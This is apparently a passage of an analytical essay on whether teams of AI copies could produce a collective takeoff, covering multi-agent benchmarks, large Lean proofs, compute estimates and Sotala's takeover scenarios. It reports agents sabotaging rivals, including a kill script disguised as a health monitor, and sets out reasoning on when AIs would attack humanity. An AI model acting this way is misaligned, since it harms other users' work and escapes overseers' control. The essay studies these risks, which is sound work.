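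Equal compute is hard to define. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. A comparison by total tokens would therefore mostly penalise teams for having every member read the same instructions. The paper also describes the matching by Kim and colleagues as looser than its own. They matched the average number of reasoning tokens but described no enforced limit for each task, and their teams with a lead averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents. If the looser matching favoured either side, it was probably the teams, so it is unlikely to explain their losses on planning.

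*Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) is more discouraging. Lin tested six team designs on ten benchmarks. At most one beat a comparable single agent, and the other five trailed by 2.56 to 11.29 percentage points. All six used GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, so the result may be weak evidence about agents that can now work for a day or more.

Comparisons at equal cost should matter most to a company that pays for computing. They matter less in Sotala's scenario, where a group may have spare hardware and no quick way to make any one copy cleverer, so even a wasteful gain would be worth having. Teams can be wasteful. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier report by Anthropic that its agents used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

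According to 冷眸's account of Anthropic's August study, 45 agents shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while separate agents found 21 using about 6.5 million. The group used only a third as many tokens per flaw, but about half of its finds were outside the core directories that the separate agents were told to search. Inside those directories, both used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The group's main advantage was that it chose where to look, which tokens per flaw don't measure.

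### Two very long proofs

The most impressive team results so far come from mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Its agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the model as working "largely autonomously". The company's later *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) gives more credit to people, saying that the dozens of agents relied on direction from a researcher and on Prove2Me, a platform for dividing up proofs. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. Prove2Me fixed this by recording how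 each statement split into smaller ones and which of those were ready to work on.

In November Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. It would be a mistake to credit all of this to the larger team, because the agents ran a newer model and had a head start. People had given them:

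- the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, with a one-sentence sketch of the classical route
- the necessary definitions and 47 proved lemmas from the September project
- a hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers, with 19 automatic reminders telling the lead how much time was left and to keep going.

The agents worked out for themselves how to prove the 60 statements and how to organise the work within that hierarchy. Anthropic gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine because, when it had tried running about 100 agents on a single machine, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

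The company Axiom Math took on a larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, with more human help. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, name 31 human contributors and publish the initial blueprint they gave the agents.

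The agents did more than transcribe, and the project exposed 34 places where the published argument needed a noteworthy repair. The most serious was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and its repair included a new result in group theory. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the team worked on this repair with two outside experts, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, both veterans of the classification, and built on a theory that Solomon had published in 1976.

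Both projects suited teams of copies unusually well. A long proof splits into thousands of statements that agents can work on separately, and Lean rejects any step that does not follow, so one agent's mistake cannot spread unnoticed to the others. Checking a known proof also depends less on the rare new ideas that Naam doubts copies can supply. The introduction to Naam's essay mentions a harder case, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people attribute the solution to a large swarm. This case is evidence that swarms can contribute to breakthroughs, but without a comparable run by a single agent, it does not show how much the swarm added.

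### Assigned work

Agents can succeed in this way without wanting the same thing. The 999 helpers in the Fermat project had instructions to expect work from the lead, and Lean would have rejected a careless proof whatever its author's motives. Anthropic's August study found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and clear results. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

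One of its experiments assigned three agents to rewrite the same code, each in a different programming language. According to 一水, an agent running Mythos prepared to revoke its rivals' permissions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a script that kept finding and killing the rivals' processes, and disguised it as a system health monitor. These agents were capable of doing their assigned work, and their ability made the conflict worse.

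Milder conflicts also lower a group's results. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a computing budget or a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped the agents that shared a budget.

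In Sotala's scenario, the copies would have to appoint the leader and write the list of milestones themselves. The agents that searched for software flaws partly organised themselves, building their own tools and gradually specialising, but in that task an agent that missed a flaw did not hold up the others.

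## Whether a community of AIs could overpower humanity

The number of AI copies that can run is the computing power available to them divided by the amount one copy needs. Estimates of both have changed a great deal since 2012.

### How many copies could run

In the companion paper, Sotala estimated that one mind could make 12,000 copies of itself on hacked personal computers. He used figures for botnets, which are networks of computers that attackers have taken over, and for Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science. The estimate works out as follows:

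1. Folding@home had 290,000 active clients, which together performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or roughly 3.4 billion each.
2. The largest botnet estimate was 350,000 machines. At the same speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.
3. Sotala assumed that personal computers would become a hundred times faster, which raises the total to 1.2 × 10¹⁷.
4. He assumed that a mind needs 10¹³ operations per second, so the botnet could run 12,000 of them.

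The result depends heavily on the last assumption. Other estimates in the paper range from 10¹¹ operations per second, which would allow 1.2 million copies, to 10¹⁴, which would allow 1,200. A single upload might need 10¹⁸ or more, which is more than the whole botnet could supply.

Home computers would also be poor hosts for today's models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on the research group's index. Its trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Hackers could split the model across many machines, but these would have to exchange data over the internet for every token, so in practice such a model needs a data centre.

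Data centres can run many AIs at once. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers in 2025, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate combines two methods, both based on the roughly 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI's models produced each day. In the first, a person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so the models would equal 80 million people. The second uses the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, the models would equal only 2.4 to 24 million people working an eight-hour day. An older method, closer to Sotala's, divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain and gives only about 100,000 digital workers.

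These workers are equivalent to human workers only on tasks that AI could already do. For example, seven million copies of GPT-5 could not run a small country, although seven million people can.

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips worldwide, about 40% of the total supply of AI computing at the end of 2025, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the minimum speed in the estimate, that is enough to run between 14 million and 570 million copies at once. The lower figure is for requests with a very long context, which are typical of agents, so it is probably the better guide here. Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year.

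The number of copies is no longer much of an obstacle, but getting control of the hardware is. Sotala worried about a "hardware overhang", in which computers improve faster than software and the first digital minds find plenty of spare machines. In 2026 the situation looks more like the reverse, since Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and might already exceed supply. AIs that wanted more copies for their own purposes would have to take chips from paying customers or earn enough to pay for them.

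### Trading with people or with each other

Sotala's later work describes how AIs might earn power. The 2017 blog post *Disjunctive AI scenarios* develops the idea of a collective takeoff by a community of AIs, in reply to Magnus Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence*.

Vinding starts from the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. People achieve most of their goals with tools, broadly understood to include language, machines, inherited knowledge and a specialized economy. Vinding says a tribe of thirty humans rules the Earth about as little as thirty chimpanzees do. Humans stand out because millions of them can add to a common stock of knowledge. An AI as clever as one person would therefore be far less powerful than humanity, and its easiest way to become powerful would be to work peacefully with human society.

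J. Storrs Hall made an economic version of this argument in *Engineering Utopia* (2008). While one AI improves its own software, everyone else is improving theirs too, so the AI does better to specialise in what it does best and buy the rest. This agrees with Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. But Hall thought a hard takeoff could still follow once many AIs were connected, because they would be much better trading partners for each other than people would be.

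Sotala illustrates this with a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human. To such a mind, a task that seems to take another digital mind an hour would seem to take a human a month and a half. The AIs would come to trade mainly with each other and have little use for humans.

Hall's scenario has the AI community grow from 30,000 "human equivalents" to 5 billion in ten years. That is a little over 17 doublings, or one about every seven months. The community could look harmless for most of the decade, because after five years it would equal only about 12 million people, less than 0.2% of humanity, and half of the final 5 billion would arrive in the last seven months.

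The rate itself is plausible. Hall's community grows 3.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run a fixed model was growing almost exactly as fast. However, people are building that capacity and deciding what runs on it, whereas the AIs in Hall's scenario trade among themselves.

The speed advantage is much smaller so far. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks at about 8 tokens a second, so a copy writing 35 is only about four times as fast, and it may need more tokens for the same task. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will be able to run a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. Price may matter sooner than speed. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging cost $50–100 from an engineer and $1–10 from GPT-5, so an AI with a budget would have a good reason to hire another AI even if both were no faster than people.

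Neither Hall's nor Vinding's argument requires the AIs to be copies or to share a goal. Hall's AIs co-operate because trade benefits them. Shared aims could come later, since ideas would spread through the network so fast that a "cultural revolution" might sweep it in minutes, leaving no time for human oversight. Sotala's 2012 post does not mention this route to a united group. Such rapid change also makes the group less predictable, because testing each AI before it joined would not show what the community might later believe.

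### Know-how, factories and crowds

Vinding's best argument that AIs would still depend on people rests on tacit knowledge, skills that nobody has written down. Oil rig workers turn the right knobs, and people read each other's faces, without being able to explain fully how they do it. An AI could not deduce these skills from a few principles and would have to learn them by trial and error.

Sotala replies that tacit knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which computers were already getting good at in 2017. DeepMind's software had made power use in Google's data centres 15% more efficient, even though engineers had already optimised the centres heavily. He also expects businesses to install more sensors and reorganise around AI, making much of the old know-how unnecessary. Amazon's warehouses, for example, store goods in an order that makes little sense to the people who fetch them.

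This reply is good for the long run, but it makes the AIs' independence depend on years of human investment. Copying could get them there sooner, because whatever one copy learns on an oil rig could go to all the others. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that identical AIs can even share the raw updates from their training. They add that watching others act may not be enough to learn to make decisions oneself, so some copies would still have to practise.

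Manufacturing is harder to bypass. Suppose a new kind of factory takes one year to design and two years to build. Even if AIs designed it instantly, it would still take two years to build. Sotala concedes that the speed advantage covers only mental work and that AIs might as well order physical goods from humans. A commenter thought this would rule out a takeoff lasting minutes or days, and might stretch the takeoff over several decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) likewise treats an industrial explosion separately from the intelligence explosion.

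The objection is more about speed than outcome. Sotala says a collective takeoff may or may not resemble a traditional hard takeoff, depending on how long the community takes to grow. In the companion paper, he calls a development over decades dangerous too. But decades would give people valuable time to notice their declining importance and do something about it.

Another commenter argued that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its size, because communication and co-ordination take time and effort. The commenter meant this as an argument against Vinding, because it implies that one very capable AI might surpass all of humanity. The argument also affects how many AIs a community would need to match humanity. Suppose a society's power grows with the square root of its population (an exponent of 0.5). Two billion minds that are each twice as able as a human would then match 8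 billion people. If AIs were no more able than people but co-ordinated slightly better, with an exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5, about 180 million of them would be enough.

These exponents are only illustrations, but they show why Sotala's interest in co-operation is reasonable, since in a very large population a small improvement in co-ordination can matter more than a large improvement in each member. Toby Ord's estimate for teams of agents corresponds to an exponent between about 0.48 and 0.70. His estimate is for a team of AIs relative to a single AI, so it isn't evidence that AIs co-ordinate better than people.

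### Enough power for a catastrophe

A group of AIs may not need to match the whole of humanity to cause a catastrophe. In a classic takeover, the AI has what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. In a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala added a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage. His blog summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defines it as a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious worldwide damage and ten million or more deaths.

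This distinction weakens Vinding's argument considerably. Doing terrible damage might take only one skill, not the millions needed to run an economy. Sotala calls skills that could do such damage crucial capabilities, and discusses biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How good an AI must be at them depends on human defences. He points out that someone who commands a nuclear arsenal needs only ordinary human intelligence to start a world war.

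The lower threshold also changes when AIs might attack. An AI sure of eventually winning would wait until it was ready, but an AI with rivals has a reason to hurry. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over today and would have a 50% chance after another year of preparation, but there is an 85% chance that a rival will strike during that year and ruin the plan. Waiting then gives the AI only a 7.5% chance of success, so it does better to attack now. Sotala describes a world in which several fairly weak AIs reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

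AI copies that share one goal would not have to race each other, so a closely united group could be patient and give little warning. A divided group would be more likely to cause smaller disasters early. Better co-operation between AIs makes a decisive advantage more likely, but it may reduce the risk of some lesser catastrophes.

People might also hand over power voluntarily. In another of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments let AIs make more and more decisions because this is profitable, until society depends on the AIs. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) stresses that the scenarios can combine, and that AIs that gained power gradually might later find a way to gain much more. AIs could gain power gradually without being copies of one another or sharing goals. Copies with shared goals would be more dangerous, because thousands of separate decisions to trust an AI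 might then amount to trusting the same one.

The legal scholar John Danaher examined what he called the "Decisive Advantage Thesis", the claim that future AIs will have decisive advantages over humans, in an article for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology. His thesis is broader than Bostrom's term because it covers being better at designing AIs as well as having more power. Danaher found that the advantages in Sotala's companion paper made a reasonably strong case. But he doubted that perfect co-operation would be as straightforward as it sounds, because some self-interest might be useful to any superintelligent machine and co-operation is imperfect even in ant colonies. He concluded that someone still had to show that the advantages were of the right kind to produce either an intelligence explosion or a disaster, and he thought the case for disaster was stronger.

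Sotala's later work partly addresses whether a community of AIs could overpower humanity. It describes skills that could cause a disaster and ways for AIs to get the freedom to use them. It does not show that such a community would want to attack, which depends on its members' goals.

### The takeoff debate in 2026

The idea that AI power will come from groups has become fairly common. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say the idea of a single godlike mind is almost certainly wrong. Like Sotala, they draw on the major evolutionary transitions, and they argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units. Writing, law and bureaucracy, they say, let societies do things that no member fully understood. They expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

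In the account by Evans and colleagues, an agent could split into copies, give each a different subtask and combine the results, but shared goals play no part. They regard conflict between agents as a resource, and want institutions to keep order by giving agents defined roles, as courts do with judges and lawyers. Government and company AIs would check each other. A commenter on Sotala's 2017 post had hoped for something similar, an AI police force that would stop any single AI from improving itself dangerously.

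Evans and colleagues argue plausibly that the explosion would be social, but less convincingly that people would keep an important place in it. They say humans remain in the loop, which is more a plan for good institutions than an answer to Hall, whose AIs stop trading with humans because humans are slow. Evans and colleagues' checks and balances would also work less well if the auditor and the company it audits used copies of the same model.

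Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, fears this kind of concentration. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. His argument relies on both copying and shared values. The tests in which models treated their own copies differently depending on the framing are a reason to doubt that copies share values, at least for current models.

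Genewein and colleagues leave the question open. They say a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-co-ordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. A single superintelligence could consist of millions of instances. They imagine both groups of nearly identical AIs with "extreme internal cooperation" and markets of very different specialists. Copying helps in both cases, but only the groups of nearly identical AIs resemble Sotala's superorganism.

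They estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, as hardware becomes 1.5 times better, investment grows 2.5-fold and software becomes three times more efficient. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, calculates that 1,000 instances would become 100 million in five years. According to this account, the report's central claim is that superintelligence would emerge from this growth even if each model stayed at human level. This claim is very close to Sotala's in 2012, and it assumes that the instances can combine their work well, which teams of agents have so far done on some tasks but not others.

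Individual AIs are also getting better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were rapidly gaining abilities relevant to AI research, and that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. If a co-operative explosion happens, each copy will probably be improving quickly at the same time.

It is less clear whether AI is already speeding up its own development. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company attributed an unusually good result for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray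 Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

Both statements can be true, because AI might do a large and growing share of the work while research becomes harder at about the same rate, keeping progress steady. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after further releases, and the head of a lab has reasons to sound optimistic. He used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI helping scientists build its successors, which doesn't require copies with a common goal or an AI working alone. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. For now, this is closer to Vinding's picture than to Hall's.

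Outsiders may find it hard to tell when that changes. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.
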